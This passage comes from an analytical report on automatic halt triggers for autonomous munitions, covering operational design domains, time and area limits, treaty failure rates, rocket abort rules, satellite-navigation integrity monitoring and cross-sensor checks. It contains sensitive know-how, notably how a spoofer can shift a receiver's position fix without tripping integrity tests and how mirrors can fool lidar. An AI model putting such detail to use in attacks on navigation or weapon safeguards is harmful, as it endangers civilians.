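The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, the most mature area, and excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It would therefore only partly cover a munition that taught itself search tactics in a simulator. Testing during development has separate guidance, such as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The office responsible for such testing admits in the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The think tank CNAS (2025) adds that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its operational performance, so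 a high test score is weaker evidence of that performance than it may appear.

The Ministry of Defence requires developers to demonstrate the AI across the ODD, including at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases, and to demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it. Developers must also define the "approved ODD", the environment in which the AI has shown acceptable performance. This is close to the validated envelope. When a force buys a civilian robot, it must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed the robot for and those of military use. For a drone built to survey crops, that difference would include jamming.

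The British rules also require monitoring in use, at a "contextually appropriate rate", to ensure the system stays within its ODD. Checking for rain once a minute might be enough during a nine-hour search, but a munition in a 20-second dive would need to check its angle and range many times a second. The rule gives no numbers and does not specify who or what does the monitoring, so an officer reading weather reports might satisfy part of it. A second volume may go further, but it is not publicly available, according to *JSP 936*, an undated page produced with Dstl, the British defence laboratory.

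These duties are also flexible, despite the word "must". Projects that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry describes its rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet.

### When the opponent chooses the conditions

Engineers can write an ODD for a weapon without predicting what the battlefield will look like, because an ODD describes the weapon. For example, they can find out at what rate of rain a seeker stops recognising launchers, and that threshold stays the same whatever the enemy does. If the munition can also detect when the rain exceeds that rate, it can halt without anyone having to forecast the weather.

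An enemy can deliberately create the conditions that a munition handles badly. If it discovers that the munition cannot see through smoke, it will start burning tyres. If smoke would take the munition outside its envelope on 2 per cent of sorties by chance, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of such cases, then 1,000 sorties would produce 20 exits and one missed anomaly. If the enemy's fires raise the share to 60 per cent, there are 600 exits and 30 missed anomalies, with no change to the munition or the monitor. The testers' estimate of how often the munition leaves its envelope is then useless, and the other 570 sorties end in halts, as the enemy intended.

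One reply is to include enemy tactics in the ODD. The imagined munition already has a limit for jamming, and its designers could add one for smoke and test up to it. The Ministry of Defence expects something similar. Its risk analyses should cover excursions beyond the ODD in adversarial environments, and developers must provide assurance about the system's behaviour wherever such excursions can reasonably be expected. The US Department of Defense requires survivability and lethality tests to include attempts to evade the AI. This approach works for tactics people have foreseen, but the ministry considers it unlikely that anyone can identify every possible input outside the intended design.

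The enemy also has limited means of forcing a halt. No army can change the season or flatten a hill, and smoke drifts away and shows roughly where to look. When the enemy does force a halt, the attack fails, but the weapon doesn't strike the wrong target. That is the better way to fail for a weapon whose main danger is hitting a bus, though a halt can also lead to deaths. The ministry leaves the choice open, asking developers to consider whether a system should "fail safe", by stopping, or "fail operational", by carrying on.

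All of this assumes that the munition can detect when it has left its envelope. Its receiver can measure an increase in enemy jamming, so the trigger works in that case. But if the enemy moves families into the barn beside the launcher, the munition detects no change and continues the engagement. The same may happen when a decoy makes a forbidden target look like a permitted one. An ODD for war is therefore most useful for conditions the weapon can measure, and least useful for those an opponent can easily change without the weapon detecting it. Area limits can cover some of those cases. For the rest, the ministry's rules prohibit projects from using AI at all where the difficulty of assuring the system leaves too much risk.

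## Limits of time, area and target class

A commander who authorises an autonomous weapon can limit how long it searches, where it attacks, how many attacks it makes and what types of target it hits. The weapon can check the first three limits without recognising anything, because it only needs to read a clock, compare a position with a boundary and count its attacks. To check the limit on target types, it relies on its classifier, which is the component that this limit is supposed to restrain.

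In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, reads the Pentagon's stop clause as ruling out weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the clause sets no maximum, so a weapon limited to nine hours and 50 square kilometres counts as bounded.

### Clocks, boundaries and counters

The time limit is the most dependable of the three. A cheap quartz clock gains or loses roughly 20 microseconds per second, or about two-thirds of a second over a nine-hour search. It needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it. The limit is more likely to fail because someone enters the wrong time zone or a power cut resets the clock. A countdown from launch avoids time zones, and a second timer with its own battery protects against a power cut.

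A timer can also limit how long the weapon goes without contact from a human. In the US Army War College study *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) suggests that planners set this limit for each mission, along with flight paths and engagement areas.

The weapon stores the boundary of the area limit as a list of corner coordinates. A standard test draws a line from the position being checked to a point far outside the area and counts how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number of crossings means the position is inside. The arithmetic is easy, but an error in the position fix can make the result wrong.

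The monitor also has to apply the boundary check to the point where the munition will hit, rather than to its current position. A munition 500 metres inside the boundary with a seeker range of 2,000 metres could dive on a vehicle 1,500 metres outside. The monitor has to calculate the impact point from the munition's position and the range and direction of the target, so any error in the range carries over into the boundary check.

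A counter records each release. A munition with one warhead cannot exceed a count of one, so the limit matters mainly for drones that carry several missiles. Someone also has to define what counts as one attack. Deveraux describes an American artillery shell that ejected two submunitions, each able to find its own vehicle, and a planned missile that would have carried 13. A counter that recorded only the missile launch would show one attack even if the submunitions hit 13 vehicles.

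Sharing a limit among several weapons is harder. Suppose 20 munitions are allowed five attacks in total, and jamming cuts the links between them. Each munition can then count only its own attacks, and the total could reach 20. The crew can avoid this by assigning one attack to each of five munitions before launch, but then the other 15 can only search.

### Why the class limit is weaker

Suppose a commander authorises attacks on missile launchers only. The monitor reads the classifier's label for each object and blocks the attack unless the label is "launcher". If the classifier labels a bus "launcher", the monitor allows the attack. Running the same check on a separate computer would not help, because that computer would receive the same wrong label.

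Limiting the target class still prevents some mistaken attacks. If the classifier labels two of every 100 buses as launchers and three as tanks, a munition permitted to attack both classes would attack five of those buses, while one permitted to attack only launchers would attack two. Any target list that includes launchers would still allow those two attacks.

Measuring something physical about the target can improve the check. Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. A car is too light and quiet to pass as a tank, but a bulldozer could be mistaken for one. Wood would therefore add limits of area or time, keeping the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or using it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines.

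This works because a smaller area gives the classifier fewer chances to make a mistake. Take the 50 square kilometres that the LOCAAS munition was to search. Suppose each square kilometre contains four civilian vehicles and the classifier has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking any one of them for a target. If the munition examines all 200 vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

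In an area of 5 square kilometres, the weapon would meet only 20 vehicles, and the chance that it misreads at least one falls to about 10 per cent with the same classifier. These figures are rough because a classifier that misreads one tractor will probably misread the next one of the same model.

Deveraux cites Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, who said that LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service. According to Work, the department's leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or mission length increased. Deveraux also blames high costs for the failure of such weapons in general, so fear of mistakes may not have been the only reason.

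Commanders could also authorise only classes that are easy to recognise. Deveraux mentions air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, although he thinks such a blanket rule would make the weapons less useful. The rule also would not solve Wood's problem, because many bulldozers run on tracks.

### Torpedoes that must become harmless

Governments set limits of this kind on naval weapons long before computers. A treaty signed at The Hague in 1907 requires torpedoes to become harmless once they miss, anchored mines as soon as they break loose, and unanchored mines within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. A fairly simple mechanism can detect the end of a torpedo's run, a broken mooring or the passing of an hour.

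The treaty is better evidence that such limits can be specified than that they worked. It gave no failure rate, and countries without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The rules also applied only if every country in the war had joined. The legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII* notes that the treaty has never been strictly applicable in any war since, though it influenced customary law on sea mines.

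The treaty also did not cover torpedoes that turned back towards the vessel that fired them. In October 1944 the US submarine Tang fired its last torpedo, which curved round and hit Tang's stern, killing 78 of the 87 men aboard. Another US submarine, Tullibee, had probably sunk the same way seven months earlier, and only one man survived to describe it.

To counter this danger, navies adopted devices that shut a torpedo down if it turns too far from its original heading. The limit is often about 180 degrees. Many torpedoes also arm their warheads only after travelling a set distance, but that alone would not have saved Tang, since a torpedo may have travelled far enough to arm by the time it completes a full circle. The turn limit needs a reliable measurement of heading. If a jammed gyroscope makes the torpedo circle, a safeguard that relies on the same gyroscope may not detect the turn.

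### Mines with a permitted failure rate

*Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 treaty on land mines, sets maximum failure rates. These apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs flat. After 120 days, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work.

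If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120. So if the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit and none of the leftover mines explodes late, the back-up has to stop 99 per cent of them:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A flat battery is a good back-up because no part has to work at the right moment. An autonomous weapon could have a similar safeguard if its warhead needed power to stay armed.

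The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996) lists 106 parties to the treaty, which entered into force in December 1998. So governments can agree on a numerical limit for how often a weapon may fail to shut itself off. The American stop clause has no such limit. The treaty's figures are requirements for design and construction, and do not show how the mines performed in the field. It sets no failure rates for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a back-up only "to the extent feasible".

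### Rockets that stop themselves

Space rockets can leave their planned paths faster than a human can react, so many now carry computers that can end the flight automatically by shutting down the engines or setting off explosives. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes one accepted way to write the rules for this.

A common rule is to end a rocket's flight when its "instantaneous impact point", the place where it would come down if its engines stopped now, crosses a boundary. The rule applies even if the rocket itself is still over open sea. A munition needs a similar check on the place it will hit.

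Before the rocket starts to endanger a populated area, another rule allows it to continue only if readings such as tank pressure and rate of rotation are within ranges that engineers set before the flight. The rocket may therefore have to stop even if it has not crossed any boundary. A munition could use the same rule at the edge of a village and go no further unless its navigation and seeker pass their checks.

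If the rocket's computer loses all tracking data, a countdown starts and the flight ends at zero. Engineers set the countdown's length in advance so that the rocket stops before it could reach a limit. For example, a munition flying at 50 metres per second that loses its position 3,000 metres from its boundary could reach the boundary in 60 seconds. If it needs 4 seconds to halt, the countdown can last no more than 56 seconds.

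Lost data may only mean a brief gap in communication, and destroying a healthy rocket creates other dangers, so the FAA advises making the countdown long enough to cover ordinary gaps. If the rocket is already somewhere it could not be on a useful mission, the flight should generally end at once. The rules should also require ending the flight before conditions such as severe vibration can disable the abort system.

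American launch rules have long demanded a predicted reliability of 0.999 for these systems, at 95 per cent confidence. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers would need 2,995 successes in a row. In practice they calculate it, largely from tests of the components, and use redundancy to reach it. Suppose one chain of sensors, computer and explosives works 97 per cent of the time. With two independent chains, the chance that at least one works is

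1 − 0.03² = 0.9991.

If both chains draw power from the same battery, they are not independent and the calculation no longer holds.

### A correct trigger and a late halt

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on its first full test flight. The rocket lost engines, then steering, and began to tumble. SpaceX later reported that the automatic system issued the destruct command and that all the detonators fired as expected. But Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, estimated that the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

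The trigger worked and its command set off the explosives, but the halt did not follow promptly. A second computer would therefore not have fixed the delay. SpaceX had to strengthen the system and requalify it.

Under the FAA's guidance, the delay runs from the breach of a limit until the abort is complete, for example when the impact point stops moving. The guidance describes hardware delays as typically less than a second. Starship shows the need to test the whole sequence and not just the command. For a munition, the test should include the time it takes to turn away from the target after the monitor orders a halt. With a 40-second delay, a munition in a 20-second dive would strike before the halt took effect.

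### How a geofence shrinks

A geofence is an area boundary that a machine checks electronically. Suppose a munition may attack only inside a square with sides of 5 kilometres, and jamming cuts off its satellite navigation. It can continue with inertial navigation, which measures acceleration and rotation to work out how far it has moved since its last good fix. Small errors accumulate, and a good aircraft unit drifts by about one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, per hour. After ten minutes the uncertainty is

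1,852 × 10/60 ≈ 310 metres.

If the munition's map shows it 200 metres inside the boundary, it may really be 110 metres outside. To be sure of remaining inside, it has to keep its mapped position at least 310 metres from every edge, which leaves a square with sides of 4,380 metres.

| Time without satellite navigation | Margin at each edge | Usable area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 m | 25.0 km² |
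| 10 minutes | 310 m | 19.2 km² |
| 30 minutes | 926 m | 9.9 km² |
| 60 minutes | 1,852 m | 1.7 km² |
| 81 minutes | 2,500 m | None |

After 81 minutes the munition could be outside the square even when its map shows it at the exact centre, so it has to halt. It therefore cannot search an area this small for nine hours without satellite navigation or another way to determine its position, such as matching the ground below against stored pictures.

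The real margin should probably be larger. One nautical mile per hour is a typical drift rate, not a maximum, and the cheap unit in an expendable drone may drift much faster. The margin also has to allow for the time it takes to halt. At 50 metres per second, a 4-second delay adds 200 metres. All of this assumes that the munition can detect a bad satellite fix. If it accepts a false one from an enemy, the margin stays at zero.

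### Are limits set in advance enough?

Wood argues that people can control a weapon entirely through limits they set before launch, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. If control required the ability to intervene, armies would have no proper control over artillery or fire-and-forget missiles, which he considers absurd. In his view, control depends on people writing the rules the weapon follows, understanding its weaknesses and being able to reasonably foresee what it will do. If a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, each vehicle's destruction results from that soldier's decision.

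Human Rights Watch goes further and wants humans to control individual attacks, not only operations as a whole. Wood replies that such a rule would also ban anti-missile systems that armies already rely on. Two other philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, object that autonomous weapons cannot adjust to the morally important features of their surroundings. Wood answers that no law requires a weapon to do that, and that we control plenty of machines that cannot do it either.

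Wood gives the example of a thermostat that he can set only in the morning, and that later cools his office while a colleague with a medical condition is visiting. He says he still controlled the thermostat and failed his colleague by not thinking ahead. This is a reasonable account of who is to blame, but the colleague may still fall ill. Similarly, Wood may be right that a commander controls a munition and is responsible for what it hits, but the munition may still need to stop for something the commander did not foresee.

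The people and objects inside an area can change while its boundary stays the same. Deveraux cites a 2018 American proposal to confine an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole complex is a military objective, the weapon can rely almost entirely on the area limit and hardly needs to recognise targets. But if the enemy leaves and displaced families move in, an attack on the complex could still fall within the weapon's area and time limits.

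Wood accepts that circumstances can change after release, even while a bullet is in the air, and says that precautions need to be more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact increase. But a bullet is in the air for about a second, whereas a loitering munition may search for nine hours. Suppose civilian convoys cross an area at random, on average once every six hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 3 per cent during a ten-minute search and about 78 per cent during a nine-hour search. A shorter time limit therefore greatly reduces this risk, but neither the time limit nor the geofence will detect a convoy that does arrive.

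## Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

A munition that relies on a geofence needs to detect when its position fix is unreliable. Airliners have the same problem when they descend through cloud on satellite navigation, and aviation authorities have set numerical limits on how wrong a fix may be, how late a warning may arrive and how often it may fail to arrive. This is probably the most fully specified halt trigger in civil use. Aviation uses the term integrity, which *RAIM and Failure Mode Slope* (Uwineza and Farrell, 2023) defines as the trust a user can place in a position, including timely warnings of when not to use it.

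### How wrong is too wrong

The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate. A receiver cannot measure its own error without knowing its true position, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed, and compares this with the alert limit.

Time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the position going out of tolerance and the warning reaching the user. Integrity risk is the probability that the error becomes unacceptably large and no warning arrives in time. Continuity is the probability that guidance continues through an operation without unplanned interruption. For weapons, the integrity requirement limits missed anomalies, and the continuity requirement limits interruptions, including false halts.

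The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the values for each operation. On a non-precision approach, satellites guide the aircraft only sideways. An LPV-200 approach adds vertical guidance down to about 200 feet, where the pilot must see the runway or climb away. The European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists these requirements, with LPV-200 using the 35-metre vertical limit:

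| | Non-precision approach | LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 556 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | None | 35 m |
| Time to alert | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 1 in 10 million per hour | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity risk | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million per hour | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

These figures assume a "fault-free" receiver, according to the ICAO text reproduced in the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Memorandum Circular No. 05-2020* (2020). They therefore cover bad signals but not receiver faults.

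The European Union commits to the full LPV-200 integrity figure for its system that corrects and monitors GPS, but not to the full continuity figure. Even in the core of the service area, it commits only to a continuity risk below 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, about 12 times the ICAO value. Falling short on continuity rather than integrity is sensible because an airliner that loses guidance can climb and try again.

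A munition has less time. If it dives for 20 seconds and needs the last 4 to steer away, a warning that takes 10 seconds to arrive helps only if the position data becomes unreliable in the first 6.

### Eight satellites and four unknowns

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks the satellite signals against one another. The receiver times each signal and converts the time into a distance. From these distances it calculates four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A clock error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to every distance.

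Four satellites are normally enough to fix a position, but four distances always fit the four unknowns exactly, so the receiver can't detect a bad distance. A fifth satellite lets it detect that the distances disagree, and a sixth lets it identify which satellite is responsible.

Suppose the receiver has eight satellites in view. Each distance contains a small error, so no position fits all eight perfectly. The receiver uses least squares, which means it chooses the position and clock error that make the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible. The mismatches that remain, measured distance minus fitted distance, are the residuals. The receiver combines them into one number:

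T = (r₁² + r₂² + … + r₈²) / σ²

Here r₁ to r₈ are the residuals and σ is the standard deviation of the error in a healthy satellite's distance. Eight measurements minus four fitted unknowns leave four degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, T follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom and averages 4. The probability that healthy signals produce a T above some threshold t is

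e^(−t/2) × (1 + t/2)

which comes to about 1 in 100,000 when t is 28.5. A receiver with that threshold declares a fault whenever T exceeds 28.5.

The receiver can then try to exclude the faulty satellite. One way is to leave out each satellite in turn, refit the other seven, and look for a set that passes. Seven satellites leave three degrees of freedom, so the threshold for the same false-alarm probability falls to about 25.9. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) notes that some receivers repeat the detection and exclusion steps until they find no more faults.

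A munition searching for nine hours could run the test 32,400 times at one per second. At a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 tests, it would have a 28 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent from second to second. The errors change slowly, so a reference algorithm by the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint American and European group, applies a 15-second budget for interruptions to 150 seconds. Counting one independent test per 150 seconds, the chance over nine hours drops to about 0.2 per cent.

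### Why a large error can leave small residuals

The residual test detects faults in some satellites much better than in others. Suppose σ is 5 metres and the eight satellites are badly spread. Six lie along a line from east to west, a seventh is slightly south of overhead, and the eighth is alone in the north, 37 degrees above the horizon. Suppose also that one distance has a fault of 100 metres and, for simplicity, that the others have no error.

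| Satellite with the 100 m fault | Horizontal shift in position | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the east, 37 degrees up | 23 m | 280 | Fault detected |
| In the north, 37 degrees up | 111 m | 24 | Test passes |

Several satellites constrain the receiver's east-west position, so a wrong distance to an eastern satellite is inconsistent with the other measurements. The northern satellite provides almost all the information about north-south position, so if the distance to it is wrong, least squares moves the position to fit that distance, and little of the error remains in the residuals.

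Engineers describe this with a slope, which is the shift in position divided by the combined size of the residuals. The slope is about 0.28 for the eastern satellite and 4.56 for the northern one. If the other seven satellites lay exactly on the east–west line, the northern satellite's slope would be infinite, and the test could not detect a fault of any size in it.

### Halting when no fault was found

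The receiver can work out its weakness in advance, because the slopes depend only on where the satellites are. With σ at 5 metres, the residuals can reach a combined size of 5 × √28.5, or 26.7 metres, before the test fails. A fault in the northern satellite could therefore shift the position by

4.56 × 26.7 ≈ 122 metres

without an alarm. The protection level has to be larger still, because ordinary errors in the healthy satellites may happen to cancel part of the faulty one's residual.

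The size of the increase depends on what share of faults the test may miss. GPS standards allow each satellite up to a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of a major range error without a timely alert, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines (2019). For eight satellites, the combined probability is at most 8 in 100,000 per hour. To keep the integrity risk at 1 in 10 million per hour, the test may miss no more than one fault in 800. Designing for one in 1,000 raises the 122 metres to about 187, and ordinary position errors add a further margin.

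With this arrangement of satellites, the receiver can support a non-precision approach, whose horizontal alert limit is 556 metres, but not LPV-200, whose limit is 40 metres. The position may not be used for LPV-200 even if every satellite is healthy and the actual error is 3 metres, because the receiver's inability to detect a dangerous fault is itself a halt trigger.

Cockpit equipment applies this rule routinely. A Garmin manual hosted by ManualsOnline describes a receiver that checks the alert limits 60 seconds before the final approach begins. If the check fails, the receiver downgrades the approach to a non-precision one, which the pilot may continue if it has published minimums.

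A munition could similarly have different alert limits for different stages. A protection level of 187 metres may be good enough to keep searching in the middle of a large area, but not to dive on a launcher 100 metres from a village.

### When every signal shifts together

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. A receiver can usually detect heavy jamming because it loses the satellite signals. Careful spoofing is harder to detect because the false signals are strong and agree with one another.

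Suppose an enemy wants to shift the munition's fix 500 metres to the east. The spoofer works out how each distance would change if the munition were 500 metres further east. It shortens the distance to the eastern satellite by 400 metres, lengthens the distance to the western one by 400 metres, and leaves the northern one alone. Least squares then fits the false position exactly as well as it fitted the true one, so T does not change. The protection level does not change either, because the satellites seem to be in nearly the same directions and σ is still 5 metres. Neither trigger fires, even though the munition is 500 metres from where its map shows it.

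A spoofer can evade detection by controlling only five of the eight signals. Uwineza and Farrell show that undetectable combinations of errors always exist once the number of faulty measurements exceeds the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, which here is eight minus four. The spoofer still has to choose the right combination, but can calculate it.

The same weakness exists without an attacker. An FAA study considers an error in the data on the constellation's orientation relative to the Earth, which would make the signals from all its satellites consistent with the same wrong position. The study recommends Advanced RAIM, which compares satellites from two or more constellations, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. The 2019 reference algorithm also includes a probability that a fault affects an entire constellation. Comparing constellations helps against accidental faults,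 but a spoofer can imitate two constellations.

Spoofing now happens outside the laboratory. Since 2023, airline crews flying near war zones have reported navigation displays that showed them far from their true positions.

Defences against spoofing use evidence from outside the position calculation. A receiver with several antennas can measure the direction each signal comes from. This can expose a simple spoofer, which sends all its signals from one transmitter, while real signals come from satellites across the sky. Encryption can also make signals hard to forge. Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, has an anti-spoofing module in its GPS receiver, according to a 2008 briefing hosted by NDIA, a defence-industry association. Galileo now adds a cryptographic signature to its civilian navigation data. However, an attacker may still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late,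 and encryption does not prevent jamming.

### Guided shells and bombs under jamming

The Excalibur artillery shell shows how designers have handled lost navigation in a real munition, though it is not an autonomous weapon, because soldiers enter the target's coordinates before firing it. According to *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, a 2004 assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, a shell that never acquires GPS in flight follows an unguided path to an impact point chosen in advance as safe, and does not explode. If it encounters jamming only near the target, it continues on inertial navigation.

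Losing GPS triggers a halt only early in the flight. Continuing without it later is reasonable as long as the inertial unit has had little time to drift. DOT&E reported a test in which one of three shells failed to acquire GPS and flew to its safe area as planned. In a cold-weather test in January 2008, two of six shells failed a self-test of the inertial unit and flew to the unguided impact point. DOT&E recorded that a third failed because the device that programs the fuze had sent it incorrect GPS data, which shows that a fix can be wrong even without enemy interference.

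Another American artillery fuze, the Precision Guidance Kit, has something close to an explicit alert limit. About five seconds before impact, it predicts where the shell will land, and if that point is more than 150 metres from the target, the shell does not explode, according to the U.S. Army. But the reported rule limits the predicted miss distance, not the possible error in that prediction. If false signals made the shell appear to be on course for the target when it was heading for a village, the fuze would presumably still arm.

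Most public evidence from Ukraine comes from confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024. More than half of the Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months fewer than 10 per cent did. The assessments attributed the drop to GPS jamming, with the caveat that crews fired far fewer shells in the later period and did not observe many of the impacts. Two artillery commanders said Ukraine had stopped using the shells (The Japan Times, 2024). A decade earlier, DOT&E (2014) had reported 97 per cent reliability for a newer Excalibur model in operational testing. That figure is not a hit rate, and it evidently did not predict the shell's performance against Russian jamming.

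Other weapons did better. After Russia began jamming JDAM, a kit that adds GPS guidance to ordinary bombs, the bombs missed by between 20 metres and about 1.2 kilometres. The manufacturer supplied an improved version, and although Russia increased its jamming, the hit rate was still above 60 per cent for much of the year. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 small bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets. Ukrainian officials said the Storm Shadow cruise missile was less susceptible because it has two other navigation systems, including one that matches the terrain below with an internal map.

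None of these figures measures how often a weapon halted. If jamming prevented an Excalibur shell from acquiring GPS, the shell should have landed harmlessly at its safe point, but an observer would still have counted a miss. A JDAM that landed 1.2 kilometres away presumably did not halt in any useful sense, though the public figures do not show whether such bombs exploded. Both weapons missed their targets, but the danger to people living nearby was very different. The hit rates also do not separate the effects of jamming from those of spoofing.

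### Does the method carry over to target recognition?

RAIM needs redundancy, a known error model, an agreed alert limit, and faults that are rare and independent.

Target recognition can have some redundancy, though less than it may seem to. A receiver tracking eight satellites gets eight separate measurements to solve for the same four unknowns. A munition can take 50 pictures of the same vehicle, but if a camouflage net makes the classifier misread one, it will probably misread the other 49. The 50 pictures are more like 50 measurements of the distance to one satellite. A different type of sensor would be a better check.

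The error model is the hardest part to reproduce. The threshold of 28.5 gives one false alarm in 100,000 only if σ is right. If the real errors were twice as large as σ, healthy signals would fail the test about 13 per cent of the time. According to Navipedia, RAIM relies on error statistics that engineers usually enter in advance. For satellites, they can get these statistics by monitoring the signals at ground stations with known positions. No comparable model describes how a classifier's scores will vary over launchers it has not encountered before. The classifier's measured error rate applies only inside the validated envelope, but a monitor for unfamiliar inputs has to work outside it.

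An alert limit is easy to apply to position, as the 150-metre rule in the artillery fuze shows. It suits target identity less well, because mistaking a bus for a launcher is not an error that can be measured in metres. Governments could instead agree on a maximum probability of attacking the wrong kind of object, though neither the American directive nor the UN expert group's draft sets one.

The assumption of rare and independent faults fails almost completely. Eight satellites form 28 pairs, so if each satellite has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault in a given hour, the chance of two independent faults is about

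28 × (1/100,000)² = 2.8 in a billion.

Early designs for receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) could ignore double faults because they assumed that satellite faults were rare and independent. But an enemy who finds a decoy that works will build hundreds of them, and every munition with the same classifier may make the same mistake. Spoofing also breaks this assumption in satellite navigation, so RAIM doesn't fully carry over from civil aviation to war.

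The rule of halting when a check is impossible is more promising, because a simple version needs no error model. If engineers know that a missile launcher and a fuel lorry look alike from the front but not from the side, they could program the munition not to dive until it has a side view, however high the classifier's score, and to halt if trees block that view. The rule would cover only the lookalikes the engineers had listed, which might not include, for example, a combine harvester.

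## Disagreement between sensors

A munition with two different sensors can check one against the other. Suppose it carries a radar and an infrared camera, which forms a picture from heat. If the radar places a vehicle at a crossroads and the camera places it 90 metres down the road, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor doesn't need the vehicle's true position to detect this.

The check works only if both sensors measure the same thing, an arrangement that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls competitive fusion. If the radar supplies only the range and the camera supplies only the type of vehicle, they cannot contradict each other.

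### Where, what and whether

Two sensors can disagree about where a target is, as at the crossroads. They can disagree about what it is, for example when the radar return matches a launcher but the thermal image matches a bus. They can also disagree about whether it exists, as when the radar detects a vehicle where the camera shows an empty road.

Disagreement between sensors differs from the open failure of one sensor. A camera that sends a black picture, or nothing at all, will fail its own self-test. A frozen camera that repeats its last good picture is harder to catch, but checking the time stamps may catch it. A camera knocked 2.6 degrees out of line still sends sharp pictures on time, but at a range of 2,000 metres everything in them is about 90 metres out of place. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that each sensor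 still appears healthy after a calibration fault like this. Comparing the camera with another sensor may be the only way to detect the fault.

Other differences are normal. Cloud blocks an infrared camera but hardly affects many radars, so on a cloudy day the monitor should not flag a target just because it appears only on radar.

Even in ordinary conditions, working sensors often disagree about which objects are present. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran two detectors on the same recorded drives, one using only cameras and the other only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The recordings came from nuScenes, a public data set, and contained 187,544 labelled objects.

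| Distance | Found by both | Found by only one | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% |

A monitor that halted whenever only one sensor detected an object would have halted for 45 per cent of the real objects that at least one sensor detected. The exact figure depends on the two detectors and excludes false detections.

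The monitor therefore needs an expected detection rate for each sensor and type of object. In the same data, the camera detector missed about 34 per cent of the trucks that the lidar detector found. Suppose it also finds nothing for 95 per cent of false lidar detections. A missing camera detection then multiplies the odds that the lidar detection is false by 0.95 / 0.34, or about 2.8. If only one in 1,000 lidar truck detections is false, the truck is still almost certainly real.

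An attacker can take advantage of this. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to make lidar detect a plausible object that does not appear in the camera image. The resulting mismatch resembles the one a camera produces in poor light.

### Scoring a gap in position

The standard test for disagreements about position uses a tracking program, usually a Kalman filter, that predicts where the target should be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Engineers call the gap between prediction and measurement the innovation. For example, the program might predict the vehicle's position from the radar track, and the camera might then measure it.

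Whether 90 metres is a large gap depends on how accurate the sensors are. The test divides the gap along each axis by its standard deviation, σ, then squares and adds the results. If errors on the two axes are independent, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) is

NIS = (gap₁ / σ₁)² + (gap₂ / σ₂)²

Here σ has to cover the uncertainty in both the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 12 metres and the camera has one of 16, the combined figure is √(12² + 16²) = 20 metres. A 90-metre gap along one axis, with no gap along the other, then scores

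(90 / 20)² + (0 / 20)² ≈ 20.

If the sensors are healthy, their stated uncertainties are right and their errors follow a bell curve, the score follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance that it exceeds a threshold t is then e^(−t/2), or 0.1 per cent when t is 13.8. A score of 20 is well above 13.8, so the munition halts.

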